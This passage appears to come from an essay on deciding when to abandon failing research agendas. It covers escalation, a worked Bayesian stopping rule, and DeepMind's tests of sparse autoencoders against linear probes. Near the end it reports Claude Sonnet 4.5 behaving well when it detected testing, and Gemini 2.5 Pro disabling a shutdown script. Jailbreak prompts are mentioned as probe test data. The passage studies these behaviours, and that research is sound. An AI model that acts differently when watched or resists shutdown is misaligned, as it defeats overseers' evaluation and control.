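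Drug companies also stick with failing projects, at much greater expense. *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2004) quotes Gary Cupit, a Novartis executive, telling an audience that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". The magazine put the cost of a drug in clinical trials at about $30,000 a day, so the extra year would cost about $11 million. The Medicine Maker reports that some companies even apply to begin human trials despite unpromising data.

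In *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (2015), Peck, Lendrem and colleagues asked what stops companies from using "quick-kill" strategies, which move the decision to terminate earlier in development. Several of the same researchers later attributed the problem to progression bias, a reluctance to end failing projects quickly, in *Schrödinger's pipeline and the outsourcing of pharmaceutical innovation* (McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues, 2020). The most harmful effect of this bias may be that better drugs go untested because failing ones occupy the staff and facilities.

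Large companies had hoped to avoid progression bias by leaving early research to start-ups, which they expected to be more ruthless. McMeekin and colleagues think this probably made matters worse. A start-up with a single drug has no other project to move on to, and its owners usually hope to sell the company, which gives them a reason to play down the risks. Cheap funding lets it continue failing for longer. Their paper is an argument with little data of its own, but its account of the single-drug start-up fits a three-person safety group with one agenda fairly well, although the group's reason to play down problems would be the need to renew a grant rather than the hope of a sale.

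### When ignoring past spending leads to bad projects

The usual advice against escalation is to ignore sunk costs, the money or time that no decision can recover, and to compare only future costs with future benefits. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) how a funder that follows this advice perfectly can still fund projects it should never have started.

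Suppose that a funder can't tell good proposals from poor ones in advance. A good project finishes after one grant of $1 million. A poor one needs a second million, and its finished work is worth $1.5 million to the funder. Half-finished work is worth nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

| When the funder decides on a poor project | Cost still to pay | Value if finished | Net gain from going ahead |
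|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first grant | $2 million | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| After the first grant | $1 million | $1.5 million | +$0.5 million |

The funder would reject the project if it knew from the start that the work was poor. Once it has spent the first million, however, finishing is better than stopping. The applicant can work this out, so even if the funder announces that it will cut off anyone who misses the first deadline, the applicant has no reason to believe it. The applicant therefore submits a poor project that a credible threat would have deterred. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, a term János Kornai introduced for state-owned firms in socialist economies that could count on a bailout when they lost money.

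Some applicants exploit this. One nuclear industry executive described a strategy of getting new plants under construction before opponents could challenge their licenses, on the theory that no government would abandon so large an investment.

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy was to spread lending among many small lenders. A small lender that can't afford the second million must find a new partner and share the proceeds. The first lender then has less reason to work hard at rescuing the project, so the project is worth less to everyone. This can make refinancing unattractive enough that the threat to stop is credible. But the same lenders may also refuse good projects that are merely slow, so preventing false continuations again produces some false stops.

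The model fits research only where finishing is fairly cheap and the finished work has a reasonably predictable value, such as a half-built benchmark or software tool. It fits a twenty-year project to develop a theory of aligned agents less well, because nobody knows how many more millions the project will need. Continued support for such work has more to do with hope than with a low remaining cost.

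### What safety groups' own accounts support

Founders' attachment to their own ideas is the most obvious explanation in AI safety, where some agendas are close to one person's research program. The public cases neither confirm this nor rule it out. Soares and Yudkowsky did drop work they had started, but founders who can't give up their ideas seldom write retrospectives.

There is better evidence that hiring for one method makes it hard to drop that method without losing people, since MIRI lost some of its researchers when it moved away from the work that suited them. A manager who hesitates because good people will leave is not making Staw's mistake, because their departure is a future loss and belongs in the decision, unlike the salaries already paid.

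Money can tie a team to an agenda in the same way. If the Agent Foundations team had stayed at MIRI on restricted funds, its donors would have been paying for that agenda specifically. If the team had then changed its mind, it might have had to ask them for permission or find new donors. MIRI preferred donors who support a range of experiments, which made it easier to end one project while keeping the organization running.

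Researchers can also persist because something they measure keeps improving. Soares's weekly sense of being less confused was one such measure, and the partial explanations Greenblatt complained about are another. Researchers can also make a sparse autoencoder better at reconstructing a network's activity without showing that it helps make the network safer. Such small successes may be more dangerous than none. Psychologists have suggested that people who are rewarded occasionally are slow to notice when the rewards have stopped, and small successes in research come often enough to keep a doubtful team going.

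Pressure to look successful can also keep a bad project going. Redwood felt this pressure when it first described its injury filter, but its later correction shows that a group can resist it. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a manager whose career depends on having no failures can have good reason to persist with a bad project, even though this harms the firm. A small group facing a grant renewal has much the same incentive.

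### The case for persistence

Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that much of the escalation literature had confused dilemmas with errors. If the evidence is ambiguous, someone who continues after bad news has not necessarily made an error. Staw's students could not work out which division would earn more from the next $20 million. A division that had done badly might recover with proper funding, and one that had already returned to profit might not need the money. When Armstrong and colleagues used the same case, 31% of the participants in one experiment complained of too little information, and 61% in another wanted more. Staw's experiment could therefore show at most that people responsible for the earlier decision choose differently from others, not that they choose worse.

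The poker experiments answer part of this objection, because the odds of a hand can be calculated and responsible players still made worse decisions, but research is rarely so clear. In a companion study, Guler's *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), investors' experience and their distance from a company helped explain how they handled failing companies but not successful ones. Guler concluded that signs of failure are harder to read than signs of progress. Some of the venture investors who kept investing may have been unsure whether their companies were failing.

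A lack of results can be weak evidence against an agenda. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of good agendas and 90% of bad ones would produce no major result in two years. A group that gave its agenda a 50% chance of being good should still give it a 40% chance after two years without a major result. If success would be valuable enough, the group should continue. Under the same assumptions, its estimate should fall to about 31% after four years without one and 23% after six.

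Neural networks are the standard example of a research agenda that rewarded patience. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks could not compute certain functions, and many researchers turned to other approaches. Interest revived in the 1980s, faded again, and returned for good after 2012, when a network from Geoffrey Hinton's group won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A minority of researchers had kept working on neural networks while they were out of favor. A rule that ended every unfashionable agenda after ten disappointing years would probably have ended work on neural networks.

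But people cite neural networks because they worked. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules by hand. He worked on it until his death in 2023, but it never produced the general intelligence he hoped for. Lenat was as persistent as Hinton, so we can't tell from persistence alone which of two such projects deserves more money. Neural network researchers could also wait decades for results, whereas a safety agenda may need to finish before a particular kind of AI arrives.

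### Telling stubbornness from patience

The neural network minority had interim results to show outsiders. By the 1990s, Yann LeCun's networks were reading handwritten numbers on bank checks. The claim that networks needed more data and faster computers was also testable, since someone could supply both and see whether performance improved. A safety group that blames slow progress on a missing resource can make a similarly testable prediction. If it says it needs better engineers, it should be able to say what they would achieve.

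Old forecasts can also show whether a group is responding to bad news. A patient group can remain hopeful after a year without results, but its estimate of success should drop a little or its expected finishing date should move back. If a team says every December that the breakthrough is two years away and that it is as confident as ever, the bad news is having no effect on its beliefs. Soares's hope for results "reasonably soon" in 2019 is too vague to check this way because it didn't include a date and a probability.

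Another check is to ask informed people with no stake in the agenda whether they would take it over, with its existing tools and staff, and do the remaining work. This is fairer than asking whether they would start it from scratch, because half-finished work can be worth completing even if starting it was a mistake. If they decline and the founder wants to continue, the founder may know something they don't, and should be able to explain most of it. Their refusal is evidence for stopping but doesn't settle the question, since the poker players with no stake in the earlier bets also tended to quit too soon.

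Finally, Bowen's defense of persisting through ambiguous results holds only while another year of work is likely to make them less ambiguous. A team that expects to be just as unsure a year from now needs some other reason to continue.

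## When stopping beats continuing: a worked calculation

Economists have a simple model of how long to keep paying for something that may never work. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) uses a version of it for several teams trying the same uncertain option, such as oil companies drilling at a new site. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) applies it to a research project that depends on outside money. A research group can use the model with four numbers to estimate when another month of work stops being worth its cost.

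The group assigns probability *p* to its agenda being sound. If the agenda is sound, it produces a recognizable breakthrough worth *V* at a rate of *r* per year. If it is unsound, it never produces one. The work costs *c* per year until the breakthrough comes or the group gives up.

The example below uses the invented values *p* = 0.4, *r* = 0.5, *V* = 10 and *c* = 1. The unit of value is one year of the team's costs, so a breakthrough is worth ten times the team's annual costs. At a rate of 0.5 per year, a sound agenda takes two years on average to produce its breakthrough.

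### How belief falls while nothing happens

Imagine 100 agendas like this one, of which 40 are sound. After *t* years, a fraction exp(−*rt*) of the sound ones will still have produced nothing. After one year that is about 24 of the 40. All 60 unsound agendas will have produced nothing either. A group that has seen no breakthrough knows only that its agenda is one of these 84, so it should now put the chance that the agenda is sound at 24/84, or 0.29. The general formula is

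*p*(*t*) = *p*·exp(−*rt*) / (*p*·exp(−*rt*) + 1 − *p*)

The group's belief falls to 0.20 after two years and 0.08 after four. As Bergemann and Hege point out, a lack of success changes someone's belief most when they are about evenly split, and barely changes it when they are nearly certain. A founder who starts at 0.95 would still be at 0.87 after two years, and would take almost nine years to fall to 0.20. Two colleagues can therefore agree on all the evidence, update correctly, and still disagree for most of a decade about whether to stop.

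### The stopping rule

Over the next month the group will pay *c*/12. Its chance of a breakthrough in that month is about *pr*/12, and the breakthrough would be worth *V*. The month is worth paying for as long as *prV* is greater than *c*, so the group should stop when

*p*(*t*) = *c*/(*rV*)

It is enough to look one month ahead because belief only falls while nothing happens. If this month isn't worth its cost, next month won't be either. In the example the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2. The time it takes to get there is

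*T* = (1/*r*) × ln(starting odds / threshold odds)

where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds start at 0.67 and have to fall to 0.25, which takes 1.96 years, so the group stops just before the end of its second year.

The table compares stopping dates. The last column gives the whole plan's expected value, after costs, for a group that commits at the start to stop on that date if it has had no breakthrough.

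| Years without a breakthrough | Belief that the agenda is sound | Share of sound agendas with nothing to show yet | Net value of planning to stop then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 61% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 37% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 22% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 8% | −0.06 |

A group that stops a year too early or too late loses only about 0.15, or roughly two months of its budget, so it shouldn't spend weeks arguing over whether to stop in month 22 or month 26. But a group that plans to continue for five years would do better not to start.

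Even the best plan leads to many mistakes. Of the 100 agendas, 25 produce a breakthrough before the stopping date. The group drops the other 75, 15 of which are sound. Keller and colleagues describe the same kind of error in their model, where players sometimes abandon the risky option even though it is the better one. So neither a false stop nor a false continuation proves that a group decided badly.

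### A rival agenda, and a slower one

So far we have assumed that the team has no other work to do. Suppose instead that it could switch to a rival agenda that reliably produces 1.5 a year on a budget of 1, a net gain of 0.5. Each year on the first agenda now means giving up that 0.5 as well as spending the budget. The threshold rises to (1 + 0.5)/(0.5 × 10) = 0.3, and the team should stop after about eleven months. It will then drop 64% of sound agendas instead of 37%, but stopping is still the right choice because the team's time is better used on the rival agenda.

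High stakes are a reason to spend more on AI safety research as a whole, but they don't favor the agenda a group happens to be working on. People who work on AI safety may object that a breakthrough could be worth so much that nobody should ever stop. This is correct if the team has no alternative, since the threshold approaches zero as *V* grows. But a rival safety agenda presumably gains from the same high stakes. If both agendas' output becomes a thousand times more valuable, the first yields 10,000 per breakthrough, the rival yields 1,500 a year, and the threshold is still 0.3.

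A better reason for patience is that a first breakthrough may lead to others. In the model of Keller and colleagues, a good option keeps producing rewards for as long as someone works on it. Suppose a sound agenda would go on producing a result worth 10 every two years on average. After the first result, the team would stay with it and gain 5 a year instead of the rival's 1.5. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that difference of 3.5 a year is worth 70 today. The first breakthrough is then worth 80, the threshold falls from 0.3 to less than 0.04, and the stopping point moves from eleven months to more than five and a half years. So a group has to decide what to count in *V*. A benchmark produces no further results once it is finished, but a working theory of how networks represent concepts might be useful for decades.

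In the case without a rival, suppose breakthroughs are rarer but larger, with *r* = 0.2 and *V* = 25. A sound agenda still yields 5 a year on average, so the threshold is still 0.2. But belief falls more slowly, so the group should continue for 4.9 years, two and a half times as long as before. After two years without a breakthrough, its belief is still 0.31, because 67% of sound agendas of this kind would not have produced one by then.

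The length of a fair trial therefore depends on how soon a sound agenda would show results. A funder that gives every agenda two years treats slow ones much more harshly than fast ones. The group has to estimate *r* before it starts. Otherwise, it can always explain two years without results by saying the agenda was slow, which in this example would raise its belief from 0.20 back to 0.31 without any new evidence.

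### The last useful switching date

The calculation so far assumes that a breakthrough is equally valuable whenever it comes. Many safety researchers expect their work to lose most of its value once AI passes some level of capability, and MIRI gave that deadline as a reason for abandoning slow work in 2020. A deadline also limits what a team can do after stopping, because a replacement agenda needs time too.

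Let *D* be the deadline and *L* the lead time, during which the team reads, hires and builds tools for the replacement but cannot yet produce a breakthrough. Let *m* be the shortest period of real work in which the replacement can be expected to repay its costs, including the preparation. The last date on which it is worth switching is

*D* − *L* − *m*

To find *m*, suppose that the replacement is sound with probability *q* and otherwise has the same *r*, *V* and *c*. Working on it for *m* years has an expected net value of *q*(*V* − *c*/*r*)(1 − exp(−*rm*)) − (1 − *q*)*cm*. The first term is the expected gain from a sound replacement, minus spending, which stops if there is a breakthrough. The second is the expected loss from an unsound one. The team breaks even when the expected net value equals the cost of preparation, *cL*.

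With *q* = 0.5 and a lead time of one year, *m* is 0.9 years. If the deadline is five years away, the last useful date for switching is 5 − 1 − 0.9, or 3.1 years from now. Switching is worth 0.53 at two years but 0.07 at three. After 3.1 years the team would do better to close, since its belief in the first agenda is also far below the threshold by then.

The best date to switch is earlier than the last useful one. Once the deadline is close enough to cut the second agenda short, every month spent on the first leaves one month less for the second. If a breakthrough on the first agenda would free the team to take up the second, the best time to switch in this example is after about 20 months, nearly four months earlier than without the deadline.

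The date also depends heavily on forecasts of the deadline. If the deadline were three years away, the team would have to switch within about 13 months, well before the first agenda had completed its two-year trial. If it were ten years away, the team could wait until the ninth year. A group whose members disagree about timelines can do the calculation for each forecast and see whether the disagreement changes what it should do this year.

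Shortening the lead time from a year to three months moves the last useful date from 3.1 years to almost 4.6. This is a good reason to have one person look into alternatives while the main agenda still seems healthy. MIRI had no replacement ready when its 2017 directions failed, and spent most of the next two years looking for one.

*On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) studies when to begin that search. In its model, someone with a deadline divides effort between an initial idea, which may be fundamentally flawed, and exploring alternatives, which take further time to develop once found. Someone who is optimistic and has plenty of time starts with the initial idea and moves to exploring when it doesn't work. If no alternative has turned up by the time it is too late to develop one, they go back to the initial idea.

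A group that returns to its old agenda near the deadline may therefore be acting sensibly, even though it looks indecisive. This result holds only if the prize is large enough to make effort worthwhile until the end, which it was not in the example above. Carnehl and Schneider also found that greater initial confidence in the first idea can lower the overall chance of success, because it delays the search for alternatives. A tighter deadline can make people start searching sooner.

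They use the model to explain why some start-ups rush to build a product before finding out whether anyone wants it. This is cheaper if the first idea works, so it can be a reasonable gamble, but it leaves less time to recover if the idea fails.

### Tolerating failure without keeping the agenda

The stopping rule seems to conflict with a well-known argument that innovation needs tolerance for failure. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) analyzes an employer who wants a worker to try a new method instead of a reliable old one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better. If the employer pays for early success or fires people who fail early, the worker has a good reason to stick with the old method. The best contract tolerates early failure, or may even reward it, and pays well for later success.

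In Manso's model, exploration means trying the new method for one period, staying with it if it works, and going back to the old one if it doesn't. The employer has to give prompt feedback, because a worker who doesn't know that the first attempt failed can't switch back. The contract protects the worker's pay and often their job even when the new method fails and is dropped.

This protection can leave an employer with people it would rather fire. In some versions of the model, promising to keep them is still the employer's best choice, because without that promise they would never have tried anything risky. Manso also found that a series of short contracts motivates exploration less well than one long contract, and sometimes not at all. If a safety group hires on one-year contracts and reviews every agenda annually, its staff may propose only agendas that are sure to produce something within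 a year.

Manso gives an example of how hard it is to convince people that failure will be tolerated. Bank of America set up a team to test new services in 25 branches and told it to expect 30% of its experiments to fail. In the first year only 10% did. The team's leader explained that the team was trying to sell itself to the rest of the bank and that too many failures would count against it. The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%.

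*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district, but the most profitable location was the school, where nearly the whole recipe had to change. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes and recorded how many ended up at the school.

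| Pay scheme | Share ending in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Last 10 rounds only, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are too low | 45% |
| The same, with a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit of tolerant pay, and a severance payment restored about half of what was lost. This result depends on the termination threshold the researchers chose, which participants could meet by following the old manager's advice. A review that a cautious, unoriginal agenda could pass just as easily would probably have the same effect. The experiment also had participants run a simulated lemonade stand for an hour, so its results may not apply to five years of research.

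*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, appoints investigators for five years at a time, reviews them fairly leniently the first time, and lets them change direction. If it doesn't renew them, it gives them time to find other money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, mostly awards shorter grants for specified projects and is less forgiving at renewal.

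The study followed around 70 investigators whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s. The main comparison group was several hundred NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the groups so that their earlier records were similar, then compared how each group's output changed. By this comparison, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

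HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, however. Its reviewers may have picked people who were about to do their best work, based on signs that don't appear in earlier publications. HHMI also gives its investigators generous budgets and prestige, and the study can't fully separate their effects from that of tolerance. Citations are also a poor measure of whether an AI safety agenda has improved safety.

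Even if HHMI's tolerance explained the whole difference, that would not show that funders should support each agenda for longer. An HHMI investigator whose idea fails can drop it immediately and keep the laboratory, whereas someone with a project grant may have to continue or explain to the funder why they stopped. The evidence supports giving people secure funding, which should make it easier for them to follow the stopping rule.

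Bergemann and Hege found that outside funding ends earlier than it should when researchers can divert money to their own purposes or, equivalently, work less hard than they promised. To deter this, the researcher's share of the prize has to be worth at least as much as the money they could divert, so the expected gain must cover the cost twice, once for the funder and once for the researcher. If the funder can see what the researcher does but can't enforce a contract about it, this doubles the threshold to 0.4 in the running example, and the agenda would never receive any funding. Few safety researchers own a share of the prize, so the exact doubling doesn't carry over, but a funder that doubts whether a team is working on the agenda will still want better odds.

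People may also give up early when they are spending only their own time. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, tested this kind of model in a laboratory. Participants typically explored less than the calculated optimum, and they responded too little to differences in the starting probability and in the value of the safe alternative. Risk aversion didn't seem to explain this. The participants had no reputation invested in the risky option, so the result doesn't contradict the escalation found among people who have to defend an earlier choice.

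### Where the model fails

Nobody knows *r* or *V* for a safety agenda. The starting probability is also a guess, but evidence corrects that one over time. With *V* = 20 instead of 10, the group in the example should continue for 3.6 years instead of two, and with *V* = 5 it shouldn't begin. Few people could say with confidence whether a breakthrough in debate, for example, would be worth five years of a team's work or twenty, so the stopping date is mainly useful for finding out what people disagree about. If one colleague wants to stop after a year and another after five, they can each fill in the four numbers and see which one explains the difference.

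Uncertainty about *r* also weakens the evidence from a lack of results. Suppose the group thinks there is a 0.2 chance that its agenda is sound and fast (*r* = 0.5), a 0.2 chance that it is sound and slow (*r* = 0.2), and a 0.6 chance that it is unsound. After four years with no breakthrough, the group should put the chance that the agenda is sound at 0.16, about twice the figure for a group that was sure a sound agenda would be fast. Most of that 0.16 comes from the slow version. This is a legitimate reason to continue if a slow breakthrough would still arrive in time and be worth the wait, but the group should have listed the slow version at the start.

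The formula also leaves out what other teams learn. If a second, equally capable team is independently testing the same idea and also has no breakthrough, belief falls twice as fast and reaches 0.20 after one year instead of two. This works only if each team knows that the other has failed, so a team whose competitors quietly drop their work will remain too optimistic. But Keller and colleagues showed that when teams share results, each prefers to let the others run the experiments, and together they run too few. Agendas can also share assumptions, so that a failure in one is evidence against another.

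The biggest omission is probably partial results. In the simplest model, an agenda produces either a breakthrough or nothing, and a breakthrough proves that the agenda is sound. Keller and Rady's *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits* studies a version in which bad options also produce successes, but less often than good ones. A success then raises confidence that the agenda is sound but doesn't prove it. How much it should raise confidence depends on how much more likely the success was if the agenda is sound than if it isn't.

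Suppose that after two years, the group's belief that its agenda is sound is at 0.20, and it then gets a result that is three times as likely from a sound agenda as from an unsound one. The odds triple and the belief rises to 0.42, slightly higher than when the group started, which justifies about two more years. If an unsound agenda would have produced the same result just as often, the belief should stay at 0.20 and the group should stop, even if the result makes a good paper.

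## Tests that can show an agenda is not working

In 2024, new designs for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for making a neural network's internal activity readable, kept beating old ones on the standard measures. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of that year working on SAEs and later concluded that such results had taught it little about whether the agenda would succeed. The team therefore ran a test whose result could count against the agenda, and SAEs failed it.

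### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. Many researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across the whole list. This can work if only a few concepts are active at once.

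An SAE is a small second network that tries to undo this packing. It approximates the list *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions,

*x* ≈ *z₁d₁* + *z₂d₂* + … + *zₘdₘ*

where each direction *d* is a feature and nearly all of the weights *z* are zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a small Google model that turned lists of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 possible features, with target levels of between 80 and 320 active at a time. If all goes well, a person can look at the text that activates a feature and see what it stands for, such as DNA sequences or legal terminology.

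The SAE has to reproduce *x* accurately while using few features. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z₁* + *z₂* + … + *zₘ*)

where *x̂* is the SAE's approximation and *λ* sets the penalty for active features. A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active but makes the approximation worse. Researchers therefore plotted reconstruction error against the number of active features, and counted a new design as progress if it had less error for the same number of features.

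This measure was convenient because anyone could compute it for any model, whereas nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. DeepMind's team hoped SAEs would lead to a readable account of any activation, and lower error looked like a step toward that. But nobody expected the error to reach zero, and the team didn't know how low it had to be for SAEs to be useful, or what they would be useful for.

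### The test against a linear probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's test in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible on today's models. They wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to other people and might give SAEs an advantage, so they chose detecting harmful intent in chatbot prompts. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which use tricks of wording to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

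The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because it uses every activation, it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as punctuation. The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to do no better on familiar kinds of prompt. It thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar kinds, because a few meaningful features would be less likely to reflect such accidental differences.

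The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the validation set had another 1,014. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful requests and made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words. The out-of-distribution set tested whether the probes still worked on unfamiliar material. Its 3,850 prompts came from different collections and included two jailbreaks and two harmless rewrites that were absent from training.

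Each score below is the probability that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Classifier | Prompts like those in training | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training set | Worse, though sometimes close after fine-tuning |
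| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's approximation | Within 0.002 of the top row | About 0.05 below the top row |

The SAE probes did worse in the setting where the team had hoped they would do better. The last row suggests that this is partly because the SAE's approximation leaves out information that matters for unfamiliar prompts.

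DeepMind's team had not trained its SAEs on real chatbot conversations, which could have explained their poor results. Smith and colleagues checked this by training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones on it. Fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe, and several variations on the procedure made little difference. Redwood's own choices might explain why its injury filter failed. DeepMind's team tested the most obvious explanation of this kind before reporting that its SAEs had failed.

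The comparison was still slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the team noticed an SAE feature that responded to question marks and realized that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences, which presumably helped the linear probe too. The probe was also nearly perfect, so SAEs had little room to beat it. The team had allowed for this and would have counted a close result from a genuinely different method as a good sign.

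### From one bad result to a verdict

The team found its result "disheartening" but not enough to change direction, since harmful intent might be a bad task for SAEs. It was persuaded by similar failures in other studies, where SAEs did worse than simpler methods at making a model forget dangerous knowledge and at steering (changing a model's behavior by altering its activations).

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which also tested probes. They collected 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another, and asked whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. This prevented them from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever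 happened to do well on the test.

With plenty of clean data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by supplying little data or very few examples of one class, and adding SAE probes still did not improve average performance. When they corrupted some labels or changed the kind of prompt, ordinary linear probes generally did better than SAE probes. A new method can be useful without beating the old ones everywhere, but adding it should improve the toolkit as a whole, and adding SAE probes did not.

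Several failed tests are stronger evidence against an agenda when they are independent. Suppose a group starts with even odds that its agenda is sound, and each test is twice as likely to fail if the agenda is unsound. One failure lowers the group's belief that the agenda is sound to 33%, and four independent failures lower it to 6%. If the four share so many people and assumptions that they count as only two independent failures, the belief falls only to 20%. DeepMind's evidence was somewhere between these two cases. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both probing studies, and their colleague Arthur Conmy was a co-author of the study on forgetting. The evidence on steering came from another group.

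The team also reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks on which they beat simple methods. The successes it knew of were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. The strength of this argument depends on how thoroughly people had looked for such tasks, and few had looked. In February 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers reporting that SAEs did not help with a practical task, and only a few reporting that they did.

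DeepMind's team decided to put less effort into understanding and improving SAEs, at least in the short term, and suggested that the field had probably over-invested in them. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploration, such as finding faults in datasets or investigating unexplained model behavior. It said it might return to the work if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if researchers made significant progress on the core problems of SAEs. One such problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature has taken them over. The Matryoshka SAE, a recent design, had already partly addressed this problem.

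The team had put so much into SAEs because they might transform interpretability, and it made this decision because it no longer thought that was likely. It did not conclude that SAEs don't work, since a method can be useful enough to keep without justifying a large research program.

### Good scores from random networks

A more basic problem with the standard measures of SAE quality is that a method can score well on them without having learned much. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so a good measure should clearly distinguish them from trained ones.

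In one popular measure, a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models often scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially when the models were large. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a fresh set of random numbers every time it appeared. The features that sparse autoencoders found in the later layers of trained models were less tied to individual words than those from random models, but the usual scores did not reflect this difference.

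Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. One widely used design explained about two-thirds of the variation but recovered only 3 of the features. Another design, TopK, recovered nearly all of them. In a more realistic test, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

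Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so for these models Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed or restricted at random values.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

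A high score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. This doesn't mean that the features of ordinary SAEs are random, because the restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal. In one version, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

The tasks in the last two rows of the table look practical, so choosing a practical task is not enough. A group also needs to know what score it would get if its method had failed. It can often find out with little work by running the same measurement on a random or deliberately broken version of the method, ideally before spending a year trying to improve the score.

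### The method of December 2025

In December 2025, DeepMind's team turned these lessons into general advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team advises researchers to start with a real goal, such as stopping future AI systems from behaving differently when they know someone is testing them. Since researchers can't work on future systems, they choose a proxy task on a current one. They check the task by asking whether succeeding at it would convince them that they had made progress toward the goal.

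They then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and training linear probes. They develop something more complicated only when these methods fail.

The team wrote that it had made much slower progress in 2024 than it could have, because it had measured reconstruction error and sparsity instead of success on proxy tasks. In the six months after an influential Anthropic paper drew it to SAEs, it had learned little about whether they could really make any activation readable. It also doubted that it could have reached a confident verdict without proxy tasks. Linear probes, SAEs and public collections of harmful prompts all existed by the middle of 2024, so the team could probably have run a version of its test that year.

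The team's main example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at noticing when it was being tested, and it behaved well when it noticed. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the best direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

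In another case, the team tested an explanation for a model's behavior without looking inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

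The method also allows open-ended exploration, within a time limit that the team calls aggressive. Researchers can follow their curiosity for about two weeks. Then they look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found, or they at least make and test a prediction about the model's behavior. If they can't, they should normally move on. The team suggests at most one extension, also of fixed length, and a conversation with someone outside the project. The limit applies to a single line of inquiry, not a whole research program.

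### Whether the test was fair to SAEs

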